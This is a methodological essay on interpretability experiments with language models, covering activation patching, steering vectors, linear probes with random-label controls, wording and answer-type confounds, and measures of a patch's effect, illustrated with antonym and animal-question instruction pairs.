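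An experiment like this also needs a baseline for the intervention itself, since any large vector might change the output. Davidson and colleagues built control vectors from the heads with the lowest scores, and from heads unrelated to either kind of vector. Accuracy was no better than without a vector, and sometimes worse, so the choice of heads mattered. Adding an instruction vector and an example vector together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, a control that added the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the improvement came from adding a larger vector.

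### Subtracting a run without the instruction

Instead of selecting heads, researchers can subtract one run's activations from another's. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used this method for constraints on a response, such as writing it in JSON, a common data format. They ran a request like "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without the constraint. For N requests, the vector at layer l is:

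v(l) = (1/N) · sum over i of [x⁺(i, l) − x(i, l)]

Here x⁺(i, l) is the activation at the last token of request i with the constraint, and x(i, l) is the activation without it. They scaled v to length one to get a direction u, then added a multiple of u to the activation at every token of a new prompt, at one layer. For format constraints, they chose the multiple so that the activation's projection onto u would match the average projection in prompts with the constraint.

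They tested four models on 163 IFEval prompts with the text of the constraint removed. Without the vector, the models satisfied the missing constraint about 10% of the time, for example by happening to avoid commas. With the vector, they did so about 30% of the time. The 10% rate matters because it shows that a response can have the right form even when the model hasn't represented the instruction. The adjective tasks have the same problem. A model that sees only "hot" could say "cold" because the words often occur together.

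Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to a topic such as Lionel Messi, but not what comes with the instruction every time. To see what the vectors contained, Stolfo and colleagues applied the unembedding to them and listed the tokens with the highest logits. The top tokens for the JSON vector included an opening curly bracket, as expected. But those for the vector for answering in Urdu included "Islam" and "Pakistan", and those for the Hindi vector included "Indian" and "India". Subtraction had kept associations with the name of the language as well as the instruction to use it.

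In the adjective example, subtracting the activations for "hot" from those for the full antonym prompt would also capture the word "adjective", the presence of a request and the later position of the query. Subtracting the activations for the partner's instruction instead would reduce these effects but not remove every association. For example, subtracting a Hindi run from an Urdu run should cancel the general idea of answering in another language, but it could leave a contrast between Pakistan and India that could be mistaken for part of the instruction.

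### Restore tests and swap tests

The choice of baseline also determines what an activation patch can show. In a restore test, the receiving prompt has no instruction, and the patch gives it the state that an instruction would have produced. In a swap test, the receiving prompt contains the partner's instruction, and the patch replaces one task's state with the other's. With the antonym prompt as the donor, the two tests are:

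- **Restore:** paste the donor's full-stop activation into the filler before "hot", and measure how much the score of "cold" rises.
- **Swap:** paste it over the full stop in "Given an adjective, state its comparative form. hot", and check whether the answer changes from "hotter" to "cold".

Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran a restore test: they patched the last instruction token's activation into a prompt made up of a filler and the query. The ACL version's description of the patching experiments does not include a swap test.

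An advantage of a restore test is that the receiving prompt doesn't contain the words of the instruction, so if "cold" becomes more likely, the information responsible must have come from the patch. But that information need not be specific to antonyms. The patched state might convey only that the answer should be an adjective, which would favour "cold" over "dog".

A contrastive pair makes this easy to check. The researcher pastes the state from the comparative prompt into the same filler and measures the score of "cold" again. If both states raise the score of "cold" equally, the first result is not evidence that the antonym state carries the antonym task. If the antonym state raises the score of "cold" more and the comparative state raises the score of "hotter" more, the states carry something that distinguishes the two tasks.

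A swap test also checks for this kind of specificity. The comparative prompt already indicates that the answer should be an adjective, so a donor state that carried only that information would be unlikely to change the output from "hotter" to "cold". But patching at the full stop leaves the words "comparative form" in the prompt, and they can outweigh a donor state that does carry the antonym task.

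Because the tests have different weaknesses, running both gives more information than either alone:

| Restore | Swap | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The state carries the specific task and can outweigh the original instruction |
| Works | Fails | The state is too general, or the original instruction outweighs it |
| Fails | Works | The state distinguishes the tasks but needs other parts of an instruction to have an effect |
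| Fails | Fails | The task is represented elsewhere, or the researcher patched the wrong layer |

Existing studies include both swaps and restore tests. Pola and Balasubramanian's experiments are swaps because both prompts name a field to return. Ye and colleagues' off-by-one addition experiment is also a swap, in which head outputs from ordinary addition made the model give the ordinary sum. Adding a function vector to a bare query is closer to a restore test.

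One experiment by Todd and colleagues falls in between. They added the antonym vector to GPT-J while it completed the text "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a query word in place of x. Adding the vector raised the share of completions containing the correct antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the text called for a synonym. This suggests that a task vector can sometimes override a conflicting request. However, the researchers added the vector to the existing state instead of replacing it, and they kept adding it as the model generated more words. They also counted an antonym anywhere in the first five generated tokens. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a single instruction state than a successful swap at one token would be.

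How much a swap replaces also matters. If two prompts have the same length and the same query, replacing the activations of every instruction token at every layer reproduces the donor run. The answer will change, but this doesn't show where the model represents the task. Replacing activations at only the full stop, or at only one layer, does test this because the rest of the original instruction can still influence the answer.

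Researchers should also run a swap in both directions. If a model tends to follow "hot" with "cold" whatever the instruction, changing its answer from the comparative to the antonym will be easier than the reverse. Averaging the two directions would hide this difference, and researchers who test only one direction could mistake the model's tendency for the effect of the instruction state.

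## Separating the task from its wording, length and position

If the activation at the full stop represents the antonym task, it should still do so when the instruction is worded differently. To test this, Bigoulaeva and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rephrase each instruction in 200 ways, varying the syntax, style and complexity but keeping the meaning. They checked the rephrasings by hand, ran them through OLMo 2 and saved the vector at the last instruction token in every layer. A linear probe trained on some of these vectors identified each task from the remaining vectors with more than 98% accuracy.

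### What the probe could be reading

The experiment covered both contrastive pairs and the four BIG-Bench tasks, for a total of 1,600 rewordings. A linear classifier can perfectly separate up to d + 1 points in d dimensions under any labelling, provided the points are in general position, so it could separate 1,600 such points in the 2,048 dimensions of OLMo 2 1B. The probe's accuracy on its own training vectors therefore means little. The evidence is its accuracy on other rewordings, which would have been about one in eight with random labels.

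The rewordings of each task must therefore have something in common at the full stop. Part of it could be the topic, since some instructions mention adjectives and others mention animals. But a probe that detected only the topic could not tell the two tasks in a pair apart, and would be wrong about half the time. The probe was more than 98% accurate on every task, so it must also have distinguished antonym instructions from comparative ones. A separate probe for each pair would show this more directly, because the two tasks in a pair share a topic.

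Even within a pair, the probe could rely on key words. Most rewordings of "state its antonym" probably contain "antonym" or "opposite", and most rewordings of "state its comparative form" probably contain "comparative". Attention heads can copy information about these words to the full stop, and a probe that detected it would be right nearly every time.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers could identify a token from its own vector most accurately in the earliest layers. However, the accuracy did not fall steadily with depth, so later layers may still contain traces of the word. At the full stop, unlike at the word itself, any trace of "antonym" must have come from another position. Researchers could test for such a trace by training a probe on full-stop vectors from antonym instructions alone and checking whether it can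 tell instructions that use "antonym" from those that use "opposite". If it can, the full stop carries information about the wording as well as any information about the task.

### Harder tests for the probe

The obvious baseline is a classifier that sees only the text of the instruction and counts its words. For each task t, it computes:

score(t) = b(t) + sum over words w of n(w) · c(w, t)

Here n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs, and the classifier learns the weights c and the constant b from the same training instructions as the probe. If the classifier also reaches 98%, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond key words. Bigoulaeva and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

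In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a user's request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. They defined eight classes of request and trained probes to identify the class from the activations of four models. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the text of the requests, using counts of words and word pairs, and sentence embeddings from a separate model. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B identified the class of 94% of new requests. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, which sounds like a request to check an inventory, but the number was in the question. On these requests, the probes for all four models beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points.

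Researchers could test the adjective pair in a similar way. These instructions are invented examples:

| Test | Antonym | Comparative |
|---|---|---|
| Usual key words | "Give the antonym of this adjective." | "Give the comparative of this adjective." |
| New key words | "Give the word at the other extreme." | "Give the form that goes before 'than'." |
| Both key words, wanted one last | "Give not the comparative but the antonym." | "Give not the antonym but the comparative." |
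| Both key words, wanted one first | "Give the antonym, not the comparative." | "Give the comparative, not the antonym." |

For the second row, the training instructions must not contain "extreme" or "than", so that the probe cannot learn them as cues. In each of the last two rows, both instructions contain the same words, so a word-count classifier must give them the same scores and get one of them wrong. Using both orders also prevents a probe from succeeding by picking whichever key word came last. The researcher should check that the model follows these instructions, since a small model may well misinterpret the word "not".

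New key words are an imperfect test. "Opposite" and "antonym" probably have similar vectors even when they aren't part of a request, so a probe could generalise from one to the other without detecting a request. The last two rows are stricter in this respect.

Some evidence suggests that probes do not depend mainly on key words. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much each token contributed to the decisions of probes that identify relations, and compared this with the words typical of each relation. The average correlation was only about 0.1, and 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors closely matched the typical words. But a probe that relies on key words would make few errors when those words are reliable, as they probably are in the 200 rewordings.

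### Control tasks with random labels

A powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself, whatever the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving the probe a second task with random labels. Their main example was identifying parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined:

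selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore favour one where the probe relies on word identity.

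This control needs adapting for instructions. Words recur, so a probe can learn a random tag for "love" in training and apply it in the test. If each rewording of an instruction had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new rewordings, because each occurs only once. Selectivity would then look excellent whatever the real probe was using. The random label should instead depend on something that recurs, such as the opening verb. Instructions that begin with "state" might get one label, and those that begin with "give" another. A high score on this control would show that the probe can read individual words from the full stop.

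*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises the design of these control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe does best on the control task by memorising the tag of every word and guessing the most frequent tag for new words, which is unlike a real language task. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is therefore a useful warning sign but not a measure of how much a model has learned.

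Random labels can reveal other shortcuts too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to predict the answers to simple tasks, including the colours of objects. The correct colour was among a probe's top ten guesses for 82% to 88% of objects, depending on the model. When Nadaf shuffled the colours among the objects, the figure was 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can do well by always guessing the same ten. The same could happen with a probe for the colours of animals.

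Length is another possible shortcut. The original flying instruction is nine tokens longer than the colour instruction. If most of its rewordings also mention "yes" and "no", many of them could be identified by length alone. Training a classifier only on length would show how many. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for a similar problem. Its probes predicted which activations from a reasoning text would lead to a correct answer when copied into another prompt, and activations from earlier positions succeeded more often. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe trained on them could learn only from position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes outscored the control probes by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The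 equivalent for instructions would be to shuffle the task labels among rewordings of the same length.

### How much a direction depends on the wording

A researcher can also subtract the average activation for comparative instructions from the average for antonym instructions and ask whether different wordings give the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

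cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, separated the task from its wording for a different contrast, between prompts that tell a model it is being tested and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and crossed them to make 36 pairs, with exactly the same task text in both prompts of a pair. Probe directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures come from averaging over all the tokens in a prompt, but the last token alone gave similar results, 0.98 and 0.35.

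Adding more task texts would have made each direction more precise but no less dependent on the wording. In the adjective experiment, more adjectives would help even less, since the vector at the full stop does not depend on the adjective. Finding out how much of a direction comes from the antonym task requires varying the instruction.

The effect of wording may weaken in later layers. In an experiment from *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), Llama3-8B-Instruct read short stories and identified the emotion in each. The researchers fitted a mathematical transformation from the activations under one prompt to those under a paraphrase of the emotion question, then tested how well it predicted the activations under the original question for new stories. Mainly in the deeper layers, it did nearly as well as a transformation fitted on the original wording. The experiment used only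 three paraphrases, all of them questions.

### From open-ended questions to multiple choice

All 200 rewordings still ask for an answer in the same basic way. Opiełka and colleagues changed the format of the whole prompt. They studied seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The prompts conveyed the concept through examples, without an instruction naming it. They used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

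They built function vectors from the heads with the largest effects in patching, as usual. To look for something more stable, they also ranked the heads in another way:

1. Record a head's output for all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair with 1 if the prompts share a concept, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the cosines and the marks.

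A high correlation means the head's outputs group prompts by concept across formats. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but in Llama 3.1 70B those from prompts with the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so format affected them too, but less. In the 70B model, the two rankings had no heads in common among the top 20 and only six among the top 100.

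The researchers also wrote multiple-choice prompts that required the model to answer with the word itself, and the function vectors still grouped by format. The separation therefore did not arise simply because multiple-choice prompts call for a letter.

To see what the vectors did, the researchers added them to prompts that mixed examples of a concept with examples of English-to-French translation. One prompt contained antonyms and ended with the word "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

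| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is the beginning of "sucré", a French word for "sweet", and the multiple-choice answers began with a bracket, so the function vectors had carried over the format as well as the concept. This example is a single query at the layer where each vector worked best in English, but concept vectors were also more consistent across formats in the wider experiment.

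Concept vectors had little effect, however, when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. They could strengthen an antonym task already in the prompt but could not introduce one. Patching also failed to identify the attention heads they came from, even when the researchers patched from one format to another. The most stable representation of the concept was therefore not the one that contributed most to the answer, so a researcher who selects activations for their stability may miss the ones that do.

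Patching can carry a task from one prompt format to another even when the formats' vectors are nearly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 70B, patching a single attention head from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the average probability of the correct answer by up to 0.23. Patching from open-ended English into multiple choice raised it by at most 0.02. A test in only one direction could have suggested that the task transfers between formats or that it does not, depending on the direction chosen.

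### Transfer between templates

Nadaf measured transfer between wordings by taking a vector from one template, adding it in another and counting correct answers. Each of the 12 tasks had eight templates, in four styles. For antonyms, the templates included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =", "What is the antonym of {X}?" and "Antonym relation: {X} maps to". Each task has 8 × 7 = 56 directed pairs of templates, which gives 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models.

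For each template, Nadaf ran 15 prompts with five worked examples and the same 15 prompts without examples, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token. Nadaf added a multiple of this difference vector to prompts without examples, choosing the layer and multiple that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

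| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Object colour | 35.7% | 36.5% |

Style made no clear difference. In the same model, transfer accuracy averaged 42.4% between templates of the same style and 43.8% between templates of different styles. The template the vector came from mattered much more. When Nadaf extracted and tested antonym vectors on the same template, accuracy ranged from 10% with "{X} has the opposite meaning of" to 92% with "Given the word {X}, the antonym is". Vectors that worked well on their own template also tended to work well on others.

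Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an abstract instruction that does not depend on style. The design supports a weaker claim, because every template contains a cue to the task, usually a key word such as "antonym" or "opposite". The receiving prompt therefore already specifies the antonym task, and the model got 46% of the antonyms right without any vector. The vector might supply the task, or it might only make the model more likely to follow the request already in the prompt. Adding an antonym vector to a synonym template would help distinguish these explanations.

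These results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues. All of Nadaf's templates are open-ended and in English, so they differ from each other much less than an open-ended prompt differs from a multiple-choice one. The measures also differ. Nadaf found that the cosine between two templates' vectors explains at most 1.1% of the variation in transfer accuracy beyond what the task explains, so a low cosine is a reason to run a transfer test but cannot be used to predict the result.

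### Controls on the patch itself

A patch can change an answer without transferring information about the task, for instance by copying the answer or by disturbing the model in a way that happens to make that answer more likely. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used two controls to check for this. The model had to continue patterns of three arbitrary words, in which the third word repeats the first under the rule ABA and the second under ABB. Wessel studied three groups of attention heads that appear to carry out the task in stages. One group identifies each word's position, an induction group applies the rule, and a retrieval group fetches the word.

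In one experiment, the donor prompt had ten examples and the receiving prompt had none, but both ended with the same two words. Wessel patched the outputs of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads at the final token. The table shows how often Gemma 2-2B followed the donor's rule.

| Patch | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Induction and retrieval heads | 56.0% | 72.5% |
| Induction heads only | 31.0% | 41.5% |
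| Induction heads only, donor with different words | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The random heads show that patching 16 heads is not enough by itself to make the model follow the rule. When both prompts end in the same words, the donor's activations might also contain the word to be copied. A donor with the same rule but no words in common cannot supply that word. With this donor, the induction heads in Gemma still produced 73% of their original gain on ABA, (23 − 1) / (31 − 1), so most of their effect did not depend on particular words. Changing the words made almost no difference in Llama 3.1-8B, but it removed about half of the gain on ABB in Qwen 3-4B.

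In the adjective experiment, the vector at the donor's full stop cannot contain the query, so the researcher can test for the effect of wording by rewording the instruction. For example, the researcher could take the full-stop vector from "Give the word at the other extreme." and paste it into the filler before "hot". If "cold" rises as much as it does with the original instruction, the effect does not depend on the word "antonym". If it rises much less, the original patch may have carried mostly that word, or the model may not have understood the new instruction. Checking the model's answers to the new donor prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

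Researchers can't use random heads as a control when the patch replaces the whole vector at a token, as in the experiments of Bigoulaeva and colleagues. One substitute is a random vector of the same length. In a separate experiment, Wessel raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% by adding a function vector, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. But a random vector is unlike anything the model normally computes, so a patch can easily outperform it. A stricter control is the full-stop vector from an unrelated sentence with the same number of tokens. Researchers can also patch other positions, as Pola and Balasubramanian did with content tokens, as long as the two runs can differ there.

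A related task is also a useful donor for patching. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied heads whose outputs resemble words that describe the task. When they patched average outputs from prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is" into prompts such as "Japan:", the model named the correct capital more often. Patching in the same heads' outputs from "The currency used in Japan is" did not have the same effect, which rules out the explanation that the patch only pushes the model to state some fact about Japan.

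The same study shows that a trace of a word is not always copied from the prompt. For the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", the output of one head resembled "cities", a word the prompt does not contain. If a researcher finds something like "opposite" at the full stop, it could be left over from the instruction, or it could be the form in which the model represents the task. Instructions with new key words can also help here, because a trace of "opposite" after "Give the word at the other extreme." would be hard to explain as copying.

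### A better-matched animal pair

The animal instructions need the most work. This version removes the differences in length, number of sentences and position:

- **Colour:** "Given an animal, state what color it is."
- **Ability to fly:** "Given an animal, state whether it can fly."

Each instruction has eight words, a comma and a full stop. If every word is one token, the full stop is the tenth token in both, and the animal begins at the same position. Wessel checked that every prompt had the intended number of tokens, and researchers should do the same here with the model's tokeniser.

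| | Original pair (colour / fly) | Rewritten pair (colour / fly) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 9 / 14 | 8 / 8 |
| Sentences | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Instruction contains the answer | No / yes | No / no |
| Key words | "most typical associated color" / "can fly" | "what color" / "can fly" |
| Kind of answer | Colour word / "yes" or "no" | Colour word / "yes" or "no" |

Without "Print 'yes' or 'no'", the model may answer "It can fly", which is correct but does not begin with "yes". The researcher therefore has to measure accuracy again on the new instruction, because it may differ greatly from accuracy on the original. Leaving out "most typical" also makes the colour question harder to answer for animals that come in several colours.

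The word "it" still comes one token later in the colour instruction. The instructions also differ in their key words and in the kind of question, since "what color" calls for a colour and "whether" suggests a yes-or-no answer. Testing several pairs with other wordings, also matched for length, would show which results depend on these words. The two tasks require different kinds of answers even when the instructions are matched.

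## Separating the task from the type of answer and from the model's mistakes

The two animal tasks call for different kinds of answers, so matching their instructions still leaves a confound. After reading "state whether it can fly", a model could prepare to output "yes" or "no" before the animal appears in the prompt. Its activations at the full stop would then differ from those for the colour question even if they contained nothing about flight. The adjective pair has a milder form of the same problem.

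Models seem to prepare for an answer format. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, gave models multiple-choice questions and applied the unembedding to the last token's activation at every layer. When they labelled the options Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D, an OLMo model and a small Qwen model still gave high scores to A, B, C and D in earlier layers, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. The earlier scores probably reflect a general expectation about multiple-choice answers.

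### Two yes-or-no questions about the same animal

One remedy is to replace the colour question with another yes-or-no question. These two instructions are invented, and each has eight words:

- "Given an animal, state whether it can fly."
- "Given an animal, state whether it eats meat."

| Animal | Can it fly? | Does it eat meat? |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | yes |
| Butterfly | yes | no |
| Wolf | no | yes |
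| Cow | no | no |

Suppose a researcher pastes the full-stop activation from the meat instruction into the flying prompt. If it carries the question about meat, the answer for the butterfly should change from "yes" to "no", and the answer for the wolf from "no" to "yes". An activation that merely favoured "yes" would push both answers in the same direction, so the test needs similar numbers of animals whose answers should change each way. Eagles and cows can serve as controls because their answers should stay the same. If those answers change too, the patch may be disrupting the model.

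Both prompts call for "yes" or "no", so this pair cannot show where the model prepares for that format. To study the format, a researcher could keep the question about flight and vary the permitted answers, for example by allowing "yes" or "no" in one prompt and "true" or "false" in the other.

### Swapping the meaning of the labels

Even with two yes-or-no questions, an activation near the end of the prompt might carry either the judgement that the animal can fly or just the word "yes". Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, separated a judgement from its label by swapping what the labels mean. Their standard rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight worked examples. They used four kinds of prompt:

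| Rule | Is the number greater than 5? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | dog |
| Standard | no | cat |
| Swapped | yes | cat |
| Swapped | no | dog |

The researchers used the first row as the receiving prompt and patched in the last token's activation from each of the other rows (the donors), one layer at a time. The donors with the swapped rule help distinguish a layer that carries the judgement from one that carries the answer word. If a layer carries the judgement "not greater than 5", the donor in the fourth row should change the answer to "cat", because the receiving prompt's rule assigns "cat" to that judgement. If the layer carries the answer word, that donor should change nothing, and the donor in the third row should change the answer to "cat".

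In the English version, Gemma-3-4B showed both patterns. At layers 20 to 22, the fourth-row donor changed at least 97% of answers and the third-row donor changed none. From layer 23 on, the third-row donor changed 99% and the fourth-row donor changed none. A researcher using only the standard rule would have seen the answer change at all these layers and could not have told the two stages apart.

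For the animals, half of the prompts could ask for "A" if the animal can fly and "B" if it cannot, and the other half could reverse the letters. An activation that only raised the score of "A" would then help the correct answer in some prompts and hurt it in others. However, a model that can produce the right answer in words may still choose the wrong letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested models with statements such as "Corn is yellow", followed by a question about the colour of corn. After three examples, every model could produce the colour word every time, but some could not reliably choose the matching letter.

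### Measuring whether the model can do the task

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used two measures of competence. Exact-match accuracy is too strict for antonyms, since "cool" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "cold". Instructional accuracy avoids this problem by accepting any answer of the right kind.

To measure instructional accuracy, they gave GPT-5-nano the instruction and the model's answer and told it to reply "yes" or "no", ignoring whether the answer was correct. The criterion depended on the task:

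| Task | What the answer has to be |
|---|---|
| Comparative | "an English adjective in the comparative form" |
| Antonym | "an English adjective in its standard declarative form" |
| Colour | "the name of a color" |

They list no judge prompt for the flying task, whose two permitted answers a program could check directly.

The judge model never receives the query, and this matters most for antonyms. Applied literally, the criteria would score these answers to "hot" as follows:

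| Answer | Exact match with "cold" | Follows the antonym instruction |
|---|---|---|
| cold | yes | yes |
| cool | no | yes |
| hot | no | yes |
| green | no | yes |
| hotter | no | no |

A model that repeated every adjective would get full marks for following the antonym instruction. On this task, instructional accuracy measures the type of answer, which a researcher needs to separate from the task. It would be better to give the judge the query and ask whether the answer is an attempt at an antonym. It would also help to score the model's output for "hot" alone, to see how often it produces an adjective without any instruction.

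The flying task has a similar weakness. A model that said "yes" for every animal would score 100% on instructional accuracy and, if half of the animals could fly, 50% on exact-match accuracy.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the tasks suit the models, based on instructional accuracies that were mostly above 50%. These accuracies are reasonable evidence for the comparative task, since a model is unlikely to produce comparatives by accident. For the antonym task, they show only that the models usually answered with a plain adjective. Thavarasa and Sukumar set a stricter condition, analysing a model in a given language only if it answered at least 85% of the prompts correctly.

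### Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly

Researchers can also filter individual prompts. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly, and Thavarasa and Sukumar dropped an item if the model failed on any of its four prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a less selective set of 145 pairs of factual prompts, on which GPT-2 XL was right only 49% of the time. In an unfiltered set like this, a small average effect could mean either that the patched component matters little or that the donor run often had no correct answer to transfer.

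But filtering favours easy queries, including some that the model answers by word association alone, such as "cold" after "hot". Requiring a correct answer under both instructions reduces this problem, because the same association cannot produce both "cold" and "hotter".

Lucky guesses can also pass the filter. A model that guessed at random on the two yes-or-no questions would get both right for a quarter of the animals. Requiring correct answers to three wordings of each question would reduce that share to 1 in 64 if the guesses were independent. They probably would not be, since a model that prefers "yes" is likely to prefer it in every wording.

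Filtering for correct answers is especially likely to distort comparisons between models. Suppose a base model gets both tasks right for 40 of 100 adjectives and its DPO version does so for 80. If the researcher filters separately for each model, the DPO results will include many harder adjectives, and any difference in patching effects could come from the adjectives instead of the training. Using only the adjectives that both models get right avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to easy adjectives. Reporting how many queries the filter removed, and repeating the analysis on them, would show how much the filtering matters.

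For patches at the full stop, filtering by query only selects the queries on which the researcher measures the patch's effect. It doesn't select better donor activations, because the activation at the full stop is the same for every adjective. If a model finds the antonym of "tall" but not of "obscure", the difference must have arisen after the full stop.

### Measures of a patch's effect

Suppose a researcher copies the full-stop activation from the antonym prompt into the comparative prompt, with "hot" as the query. The table gives invented logits for a four-token vocabulary in the two unpatched runs and after three possible patches. The first patch transfers some of the antonym task, the second raises every logit by 3, and the third damages the model so that it prefers "dog".

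| Token | Receiving run | Donor run | Transfer | Uniform rise | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| hotter | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| warm | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The simplest measure is the change in the logit of the donor's answer. For the transfer patch it is:

logit(cold, patched) − logit(cold, unpatched) = 4 − 2 = 2

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the answer's position when the tokens are in order of their logits. "Cold" moves from third place to first:

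1/1 − 1/3 = 0.67

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes to the donor's answer. Here the answer changes from "hotter" to "cold", so this item counts as a flip. If the same happened for seven of ten adjectives, the flip rate would be 70%.

For the fraction of the logit gap recovered, let D be the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "hotter". D is −3 in the receiving run, 5 in the donor run and 1 after the patch, so the patch closes half of the gap:

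(D(patched) − D(receiving)) / (D(donor) − D(receiving)) = (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5

Thavarasa and Sukumar compare only the two labels when they look for a flip, and they count it only if those labels together hold at least 0.30 of the probability. After the transfer patch, "cold" and "hotter" hold:

(e⁴ + e³) / (e⁴ + e³ + e² + e⁰) = 0.90

The table applies all of these measures to the three patches.

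| Measure | Transfer | Uniform rise | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of "cold" | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Change in reciprocal rank of "cold" | +0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cold" scores above "hotter" | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of the two labels together | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Flip under the 0.30 rule | yes | no | no |
| Fraction of the logit gap recovered | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### How each measure can mislead

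The uniform rise looks like the most successful patch if we measure only the logit of "cold", although it leaves every probability unchanged. Bigoulaeva and colleagues preferred reciprocal rank because unusually large activations can have this effect. In object counting, one of their BIG-Bench tasks, the best patch in the 1B base model raised the correct answer's logit by 8.72, but no patch of one or two layers improved the answer's average reciprocal rank by enough to show at two decimal places. The answer may have stayed far down the ranking, or the patch may have raised the logits of competing answers just as much.

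Reciprocal rank is unaffected by a uniform rise, but changes in rank near the top of the list affect it much more than changes further down. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5, while moving from hundredth to tenth adds only 0.09. An average gain of 0.16 could therefore mean that about a third of the answers moved from second place to first, or that about a sixth moved to first from far down the list.

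It is also subject to the answer-type confound. Suppose a patch conveys only that the answer is "yes" or "no", and so ranks these two words first and second in random order. The correct answer's average reciprocal rank would be 0.75, even though the patch carries no information about flight. If a patch conveyed only that the answer is one of ten colours, and ranked those colours in the top ten places in random order, the average would be 0.29. The flying task could therefore appear to have a much stronger instruction state than the colour task only because it has fewer possible answers.

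The fraction of the logit gap recovered does not change when the logits of both answers rise by the same amount. With two yes-or-no questions, it therefore excludes any effect that makes "yes" and "no" equally more likely. Neither this measure nor the flip rate solves the problem for the original animal pair, because an activation that only makes a colour word more likely still raises "black" relative to "yes".

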